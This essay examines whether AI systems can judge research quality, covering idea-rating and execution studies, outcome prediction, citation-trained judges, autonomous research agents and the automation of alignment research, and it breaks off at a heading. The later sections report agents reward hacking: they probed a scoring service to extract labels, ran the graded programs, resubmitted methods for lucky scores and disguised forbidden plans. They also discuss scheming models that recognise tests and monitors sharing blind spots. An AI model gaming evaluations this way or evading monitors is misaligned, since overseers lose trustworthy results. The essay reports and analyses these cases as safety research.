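The easiest way to assess a research idea is to ask experts to rate it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing to each propose a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in one style so that the writing wouldn't reveal their source to the 79 expert reviewers. The AI's ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the human ones, did not differ significantly.

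Most of the researchers thought of their ideas on the spot, and on average they placed them in about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the human ideas weren't their best. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with how exciting (0.85) and novel (0.73) they found an idea, but hardly at all with how feasible they thought it was (0.10).

To test whether the ideas worked, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. Humans had proposed 19 of the ideas and the AI had proposed 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. A separate group of 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing whose ideas they were.

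| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures, erasing the AI's early lead. The human ideas finished ahead, but none of the final differences was significant when each idea counted once. Most were significant when each review counted separately, but that overstates the evidence because several reviews of one project aren't independent. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the people had better ideas.

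The comments help explain the fall. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work and said the paper would be exciting if it did. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. Six of the AI's proposals had impressed people partly by promising large human studies, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save money. Leaving those six out didn't change the result.

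Both rounds measured reviewers' approval, but in the second round reviewers could see the experimental results, which should have brought their approval closer to quality. Scores before and after the experiments correlated only weakly in most cases, and for excitement about the AI's ideas the correlation was moderately negative. If that pattern holds beyond these 24 ideas, training a model to excite reviewers could make its ideas worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and a current model might well propose ideas that hold up better, but the reviewers' difficulty in judging untested ideas is less likely to have changed.

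### When reviewers disagree, and when they agree

Expert reviewers also disagree with one another about untested ideas. In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether the groups agreed on which ideas belonged in the top quarter and which in the bottom. They agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of finished papers at two of the main machine learning conferences agreed more often, 66.0% of the time at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% at ICLR 2024.

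NeurIPS tested the reliability of its reviewing in 2014 and again in 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. These two figures are consistent. Suppose each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagree on 250. Then the first committee accepts 125 papers that the second rejects, which is half of the first committee's acceptances. If both committees had chosen their 250 papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 375, so reviewers do detect something in the papers, though luck decides many cases.

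More reviewers would reduce luck of this kind, but not the mistakes that reviewers share. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a test of 15 people with at least two years' experience of A/B tests, in which a company shows different visitors different versions of a web page and measures which does better. They predicted the results of 50 completed tests and were right 48.5% of the time. A majority vote got 24 of the 50 right. Yet they agreed with one another far more than chance would explain. If n judges' answers have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

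n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges. With 15 judges and a correlation of 0.54, that comes to about 1.8. Designing web pages isn't research, but it shows that experienced people can share a theory of what works, agree because of it, and be no better than a coin toss.

This also limits what we can conclude when an AI judge agrees with experts. In an experiment from *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a language model that compared research reports matched the majority verdict of five experts on 8 of 10 pairs, and agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. The model could therefore replace one of the experts cheaply, but its agreement with them doesn't show that they were right. Ten pairs is also a very small sample.

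### Predicting which idea will win

Predictions about which research ideas will work can be checked against experimental results instead of reviewers' opinions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and recorded which idea had won on more benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding and summarising older papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than anything the model had learned about, and it picked the winner 77% of the time. Without the training, it did about as well as guessing, although the strict scoring marked a prediction wrong if it changed when the two ideas swapped places.

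Wen and colleagues also gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 experts, five for each topic. The trained system got 29 right. A majority vote of the experts got 22 right, although individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time. The seven-pair difference could be partly luck, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each prediction. The system was right 63.6% of the time on ideas from Si and colleagues' execution study, whose results were unpublished at the time. That score is modest, but it is the least likely to reflect clues the system had picked up from published papers.

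This work measures an idea's quality by benchmark scores, which don't depend on whether anyone liked the idea. But the system doesn't help anyone judge the reasons for its verdicts. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before choosing, its accuracy was 48%. The version that predicted well gave only an answer, so a research director using it would have to rely on its track record. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, using public leaderboard results.

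Setting a budget requires knowing how much better one idea is than another, not just which is better. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had three models propose and carry out changes to programs for eight old machine-learning competitions. Five current models then predicted how much each of 269 changes would raise or lower the score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49).

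Bansal and colleagues use a simple statistical model to turn R² into a measure of usefulness. If someone picks the idea that a model ranks highest, then on average

gain from the chosen idea = √R² × gain from the best idea

with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5 this gives 70% of the best possible gain without running a single experiment. For Kimi K3, the weakest of the five with an R² of 0.13, it gives 36%.

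Every model underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of 1.2. A laboratory that relied on such forecasts would undervalue ambitious ideas, which are worth trying because they have a small chance of a large gain. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another. Half of the changes were meant to lower the score, which may have made the direction of an effect easier to predict than it would be for ideas that researchers hope will work.

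Predictions are more useful if they come with reliable confidence estimates. *SciPredict* (2026) tested how well models and human experts predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. Their overall accuracy was similar, at 14% to 26% for the models and about 20% for the experts, but the experts could tell which of their predictions were likely to be right. They were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered impossible to predict without an experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. A laboratory could therefore use the experts' predictions to decide which experiments to skip, but the models' predictions would be of little help.

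### Citations as a reward

Benchmarks can rank two methods with the same goal, but they can't show whether the goal was worth pursuing. For that, several researchers have turned to citations, which accumulate over years and involve far more people than a review does. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, go as far as to define the potential impact of a paper p by them:

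I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

where c₁ is the number of citations the paper receives in its first year, c₂ the number in its second, and so on, and E is the expected value. On this definition, a model has taste if it can tell which of two papers has the higher I and can propose ideas with a high I of its own.

Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period and trained models to pick the one with more citations. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model did equally well on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training pairs. Training also improved accuracy when both papers in a pair shared a prominent author, so the model hadn't simply learned to recognise famous names.

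Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas, and each idea earned a reward based on how many of the others it beat in the judge's comparisons. Three leading language models preferred the trained generator's idea to the original model's for 81.5% of the test papers. When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the figure was still 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the generator on a language model's preferences, not from what the judge had learned from citations. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on other language models to compare the ideas and that nobody carried any of them out.

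The judge was trained to predict citations, which measure approval, or perhaps only attention. A paper can be cited because it is right, because it is fashionable, or because many people want to refute it. The judge also did well at predicting which papers got higher review scores (88.5%) and which got more attention online (86.3%). Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned something general about scientific value, but learning what catches people's interest would naturally produce the same result.

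Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, also train an idea generator to earn high predicted citation counts. They call citations a noisy proxy for how far other scholars take up an idea. To guard against circularity, they compare the generator's ideas with real ones from the past, but this comparison still gives more weight to ideas that were cited more. *IdeaTaste* (2026) separates two questions that training on citations doesn't distinguish, namely whether a model proposes what researchers went on to pursue, and whether its remaining proposals are weak or just untried. The second question matters most to a laboratory looking for a direction that its rivals have missed, and it can't be answered from past citations. *IdeaTaste* leaves it to human reviewers who don't know where the ideas came from.

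Rubrics have the same problem. Experts usually preferred the research plans from Goel and colleagues' rubric-trained model, but nobody carried out those plans. Of these training methods, only the ones that teach a model to predict which idea will perform better use experimental results as the target, and they train it to compare ideas instead of generating them.

### Six days on an unpublished question

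Separate tests of ideas and predictions leave out the decisions researchers make during a project, so Kirgis and colleagues gave agents whole projects. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 try to answer each one. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own use of Claude, separate funds for experiments, and full web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

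One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction on this point had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The original authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own.

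The agents failed afterwards, when they had to choose what to pursue and when to stop. They abandoned ambitious ideas before the evidence justified it, then kept working on weak papers. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours, using small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left, it stopped looking and wrote a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

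Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use them to train better researchers. They add that this experiment can't show whether AI reviewers can do so, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

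The grades measure approval, but the graders had spent months on the same questions. They knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The sample was small, with only two questions. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent couldn't simply report that it had failed. Neither agent used even half of its $3,000, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

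A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, had similar results. The agent improved on the earlier run by finding real data, but it used up its $3,000 budget in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and little on testing the one it chose. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had restricted the model's abilities in AI research. Stronger models have appeared since, and they may have better judgment.

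### What the laboratories count

AI companies describe faster progress, but mostly on work whose direction someone has already chosen. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and, in OpenAI's words, "still set our research priorities". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in. A system could be excellent by OpenAI's definition without having any taste, because the definition covers only work that someone has already decided is worth doing. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

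Anthropic published its own index the same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it leads. Anthropic notes that its own models did the rating, so the index could be too high if Claude overrates work like its own. Bansal and colleagues found no such favouritism when models predicted the results of their own ideas, but those predictions were numbers that an experiment would check. Kirgis and colleagues point out that in an earlier post on AI systems that build their successors, Anthropic also relied on a language model to judge Claude's success at open-ended work.

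A single percentage can't show which parts of research remain with people. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed record, named after a database that lists the tasks in about 1,000 American occupations. It divides the work of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for signs of trouble. Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5:

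| Rating | What current AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, without changing how people work |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

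Epoch AI divided tasks that require taste more finely than others because people disagree about them most. One example is deciding whether to use a training recipe at a larger scale. This finer division matters because an average rating could obscure these tasks. If a company had 57 tasks rated 5 and three rated 1, its average would be 4.8, even if those three determined what everyone else worked on.

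The ratings are Epoch AI's subjective estimates, and it invites corrections. It also warns that future systems may do research differently from humans, in which case some of the tasks would disappear without anyone automating them. Writing a memo for colleagues might be one. Taste could be another, because a system that can run every promising experiment has less need to predict which will work.

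### Does taste show up in benchmark scores?

The optimists' best reply is that in capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more able, results eventually test taste. A laboratory that chooses good directions builds better models, and better models score higher. Ryan Greenblatt made a version of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Developers can give a model thousands of small research tasks, such as training a tiny language model to a given standard as fast as possible, and reward it based on the result. He thinks AI research is in some ways better suited to this than mathematics. A mathematician often can't tell whether she is close to a proof, but someone trying to double the speed of training can see when she is halfway there. Improvements also tend to add up rather than interfere with one another. Greenblatt expects the resulting skill to carry over well, though not perfectly,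 to full-scale research.

Dwarkesh Patel replied with the example of scaling laws, which let developers predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. They led to better models, but somebody first had to think of looking for them, and rewarding a model for speeding up one small training run would have given it little incentive to do so. Greenblatt answered that machine learning is shallow compared with mathematics, and that scaling laws are easy to explain. He thought AI systems lacked a feel for practical detail, such as which settings to try and roughly what an experiment will show, more than the capacity for deep insight. He put their present level at about that of a mediocre human researcher, which he said isn't much help.

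If Greenblatt is right about what is missing, short experiments can supply it. Bansal and colleagues' results give him some support, since the best current models already predict the effects of small changes fairly well, and every new experiment could be used to train them further. The critics' third premise looks weak in that part of research, because nobody has to approve of a change to the training code if a program can measure its effect.

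The argument is less convincing for larger decisions. Suppose a laboratory makes forty changes to its methods over six months and its next model scores ten points higher. To find out which changes raised the score, it would have to retrain the model forty times, leaving out one change each time, and few laboratories would pay for that at full scale. Small runs are cheaper, but a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. A research director may therefore see only a few clear results a year, far short of the rapid feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuition needs to be trustworthy.

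Competitors' results give a laboratory some evidence about the research directions it rejected. If one company pursues longer reasoning and another pursues larger models, their benchmark scores give some idea of which chose better, but the companies also differ in money, data and staff. The comparison is also only as reliable as the benchmarks, which somebody has to choose. A laboratory that judged its directions by SWE-bench Verified scores would have favoured research that helped models satisfy that benchmark's faulty tests.

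The strength of this reply depends on how much of capabilities research consists of raising a known score. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much does, and they allow that progress might not require the open-ended skills they tested. If most of the research does consist of this, AI systems could take over a large part of the work while people choose a handful of targets each year. Those people would still judge by approval, but competition from rival laboratories and disappointing models would lead them to correct some of their mistakes. Alignment researchers have no agreed score that could help them correct theirs.

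## Alignment research as work that cannot be safely tested

A laboratory that picks a poor direction in capabilities research eventually sees disappointing scores, but a poor choice in alignment research may go unnoticed until people are relying on a dangerous system. Yet a leading plan for making very capable AI safe is to have AI systems do much of the alignment research. Jan Leike described an early version in the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI, where he then worked, would train an AI system to be roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then have it work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

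Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) explains the appeal of automating this work. Human researchers are few and slow. If AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while only people work on its safety, those people will probably run out of time. Carlsmith also thinks an AI system that matches the best human alignment researchers would be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence. But developers can't build such a system, or trust one, unless somebody can tell good alignment research from bad.

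### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. Some research consists of raising or lowering a number, such as a model's error in predicting internet text. In alignment research, the number might be how often a model flatters its users or cheats on a task. A program can compute many of these numbers, so this kind of research suits automatic training best.

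Much other alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science. Researchers who study a model's internal workings, for example, need judgment to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, but they can usually test an interpretation's predictions with another experiment. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work in physics and biology, and sees no reason why they should do much worse in alignment.

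Carlsmith is most worried about conceptual research, which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate. In alignment, this covers criticism of methods that nobody can test yet, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, overall strategies, and arguments that a particular system is safe. He expects this work to be the hardest to evaluate because researchers must rely on thought and argument, without experiments or formal proofs to settle disagreements, and disagreements in such fields tend to last. Alignment researchers already disagree about which existing work is good, so a developer who wants an AI system to match the top experts must first decide who they are.

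One objection is that anyone who thinks people could eventually solve alignment by themselves must also think they could recognise the solution. Carlsmith answers that readers of human research know something about how it was produced, and usually have good reason to think that a colleague was trying to find the truth, not just to please them. They may have no such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on the content of its work. Developers could try to make up for this by studying how a model's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they can't.

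Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about this. He suggests automating empirical research first, then running huge numbers of experiments on oversight methods and models' internal workings. The improved methods would help people judge conceptual research. He doesn't think anyone needs major untestable advances before building the first expert-level AI researcher, though he concedes that the argument for trusting it would be partly conceptual. Some conceptual questions have also become empirical, such as whether models will deceive their developers.

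*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) takes a less hopeful view of the same division of labour. It argues that AI is rapidly taking over technical work, while the bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which ones matter. Africa thought AI was unlikely, within 18 months, to replace human judgment about whether a precise question captures the original concern. The last step of Carlsmith's plan depends on the same kind of judgment, since oversight methods that worked on questions with known answers then have to work on questions without them.

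### Direct feedback and safe feedback

Charlie Griffin, writing for his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains the difficulty without relying on the idea of conceptual research. He argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that feedback often involves a trade-off between directness and safety. For example, giving a new drug to patients tests it directly but could kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may not show how patients would respond.

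Developers who want AI to make money could reward a system for increasing the value of a pretend trading account, a real one, or a whole company by any legal means. Each option measures what they want more directly than the one before, but exposes them to greater financial and legal risk. Even a reckless company that chose the riskiest option, though, could usually learn from a failure and try again.

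This also helps with tasks that are hard to judge in isolation. Nobody has a formula for a good document on company culture, but such a document may eventually affect profits. Likewise, a good idea in capabilities research should eventually raise benchmark scores. Griffin argues that developers can collect this feedback without much danger, although automating the research could still produce a misaligned system.

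The direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligence and see whether it caused a catastrophe. If it did, nobody could count on a chance to correct it and try again. A developer could safely reward research that experts like, but models would then learn to produce research that appeals to experts, whether or not it works. Griffin thinks the prospects for automated alignment research depend on whether there are tasks between these two, with feedback that is both fairly direct and fairly safe. If there are none, capabilities research could keep pulling ahead, and alignment could fail even if the problem had a solution. A solution for each new level of capability has to exist by the time systems reach that level.

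Griffin traces the dispute to disagreements about how much research on current models teaches us about superhuman ones, and about whether AI will improve gradually or in jumps. One reader replied that progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. If that continues, tests of one model should be fairly direct evidence about the next, which would provide much of the feedback that Griffin says may be missing. But small steps in ability can lead to a large change in behaviour. For example, a system that cooperates because it would fail at anything else might stop cooperating once it could succeed at something else.

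Another reader pointed out that even if a few experts could verify the research, company heads, governments and funders would still have to take the experts' word for it. American army officers similarly had to trust physicists' calculations that an atomic bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

### How an honest safety assessment could be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues, at the same institute, apply these concerns to the overall safety assessment, a combined estimate from many pieces of evidence of how likely an AI system is to be dangerously misaligned. They imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Agent N helps people to study agent N+1 and estimate

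P(agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

A developer could use agent N to help estimate how likely it is that agent N+1 isn't scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys agent N+1, which then helps to assess agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues argue that these assessments could be badly wrong even if the first agent isn't scheming and nobody sabotages the research.

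The argument starts from the premise that researchers can't safely test an advanced AI system directly, so they have to rely on proxies. They might score the system's answers on an honesty test, look for warning signs in its internal activity, or study weaker models they have deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to decide how much to infer about the advanced system from the results.

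People make systematic mistakes in such decisions, and agents trained on their judgments learn the same mistakes. Even tasks that look clear-cut involve such decisions. An agent that searches for dangerous behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret an ambiguous response. At first, people would make the most important judgments and put the assessment together. Later, agents would also invent the measures of success, and people would act more like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders. A hidden flaw in one of those measures would affect every study that used it.

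Human research also contains undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI errors may be harder to catch. Besides the effect of training agents on approval, agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name an experiment file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model being studied that it is in a test. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and a solution for superintelligence may depend on concepts that people can't follow.

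These are reasons to expect a problem, but nobody has shown that AI-written alignment research contains more undetected errors than human research after equally careful review. The revealing file name is also easy to fix once someone notices it, and reviewers can check for it afterwards. The argument is stronger for mistakes that don't repeat in a recognisable form. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could help settle this, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance.

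### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that an agent isn't scheming but all rely on the same theory of how language models behave. They give no figures, but a simple numerical example shows how much this could matter.

Suppose that before any experiments there is a 20% chance that the agent is scheming. Ten experiments then give favourable results. A sound agent would always produce a favourable result, while a scheming one would do so half the time. If the experiments are independent, a scheming agent would pass all ten with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. By Bayes' rule,

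P(scheming | ten favourable results) = (0.2 × 1/1,024) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/1,024) ≈ 0.02%

Now suppose that all ten experiments assume a scheming agent can't recognise a test. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case the agent would behave well in every experiment and the results would be uninformative. The probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is now 0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.101, so

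P(scheming | ten favourable results) = (0.2 × 0.101) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.101) ≈ 2.5%

The risk is about a hundred times higher than it seemed, although the experimental results are the same. Running more experiments of the same kind hardly helps.

| Chance that the shared assumption fails | Risk after 10 favourable results | Risk after 100 favourable results |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.02% | Practically zero |
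| 1% | 0.27% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The assessment therefore depends mainly on how likely the assumption is to fail, and none of these experiments measures that. A program can do the arithmetic, but somebody has to notice the assumption and estimate how much to trust it.

Evidence is much more useful when it relies on different assumptions. If five experiments depend on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently has a 10% chance of failing, the risk falls to about 0.4%. This is a good reason to use varied methods, but people still have to judge whether the assumptions are independent. Copies of the same AI model share their training, and human reviewers often think alike. Bowkis and colleagues add that papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns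 to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at once.

Basing the assessment on a few key papers would make the dependence easier to see, but people would have to trust whoever chose the papers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring those studies by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them. Safety engineers also have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Existing forms of debate don't solve the problem, because every step in the argument may be true.

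### Leike's case for judging the research

Leike is more confident that people can judge alignment research. In the 2023 talk where he described levels of AI assistance, he claimed that such research, like academic research in general, is easier to evaluate than to produce. If AI assistants were good enough at finding flaws, people could get all the alignment research that has no flaw they would recognise if it were pointed out.

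He granted that AI systems would have an incentive to make proposals that look good but contain some deep flaw. He answered that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a human researcher with a good idea couldn't convince anyone else of it either. The field would then have to wait for everybody to have the same idea independently, which he found hard to believe.

The spread of good ideas shows that people can often recognise them, but not that they reject bad ones. Suppose a reviewer accepts every sound proposal and half of the unsound ones. If only 10 of 100 proposals are sound, she will accept those 10 along with 45 unsound ones. Training AI systems on her approval would make this worse.

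Leike's later writing is more cautious about tasks that are both fuzzy and hard. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) reports that his team had made little progress on these tasks, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. The team's best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques had little to improve. Leike also warns that once people no longer understand what models are doing on many tasks, improving them will feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

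He calls automated alignment research itself a hard fuzzy task, but thinks it may not have to wait for a general solution to such tasks, because alignment research covers many areas. Researchers at Anthropic, including Leike, have since tried to automate some of the areas where success is easiest to measure.

### Agents that do alignment research

One of these is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's faulty labels. It stands in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, scored methods by the performance gap recovered:

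PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% when trained on the teacher's labels but would score 80% with correct labels, the PGR is 0.75. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers was better, with existing preference data as the answer key. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

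The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked, so they found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. On a version of the task about judging code, they ran the programs. The researchers patched the environment, but the agents found new exploits.

The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but not on code. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough. They conclude that designing good evaluations is replacing having and testing ideas as the bottleneck for this kind of research.

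*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) used an agent to reduce measured failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The most extensive test so far came in August, when *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave agents ten failures to reduce in small open models. These included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.

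For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel and shared their findings. Each agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about half an hour, received a score and tried to improve on it.

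The score came from three to five benchmarks for each failure. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a method's result on one benchmark was

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

Raising a score from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of only 40%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. They also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

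The agents succeeded on all ten failures. According to Anthropic's summary, their methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced nearly all the failures in audits with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

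Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods, spending up to eight hours on each. On all seven failures for which the researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Starting the agents from the human ideas didn't change their performance.

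In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce the same ten failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The test resembles the process Bowkis and colleagues describe, in which one AI system helps align a stronger one, although the early version had already received some alignment training.

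### What the scores depend on

The first version of the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, contrasted its experiment with the dangerous cases that Bowkis and colleagues describe, saying that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version instead contrasts benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance with open-ended human judgment. Its title also drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

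The new wording is more accurate. Some of the benchmarks apply a fixed rule, but others use a language model to grade answers or whole conversations. People also chose the ten failures and the benchmarks, and decided what would count as deception or sycophancy. As with a formal specification, much of the judgment came before the work began, and an agent could still benefit from anything the benchmarks failed to measure.

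Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. They didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and some may appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment much slower. Alignment could then fall behind capabilities, as Griffin fears.

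Good scores on several benchmarks also can't rule out a shared weakness. The unseen benchmark and the Petri audits are good evidence that the agents did more than learn the quirks of particular tests, especially since optimising for a single benchmark hadn't produced general improvements. But a capable model that recognised tests and behaved well in all of them would also pass these checks, like the scheming agent in the ten experiments.

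The monitoring has a similar limitation. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the agents' transcripts and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format or tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the agents were copies of the same model as the monitor, so the two could share blind spots. Many of the agents also discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, which Anthropic warns future models might not do.

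All of this work falls into Carlsmith's category of raising a number, where the optimists have a strong case. Once people set the targets, agents can find better methods than experienced researchers propose in a day. But to decide whether the resulting model is safe to deploy, Anthropic will have to judge whether the numbers measure the right things.

### When people could defer to AI

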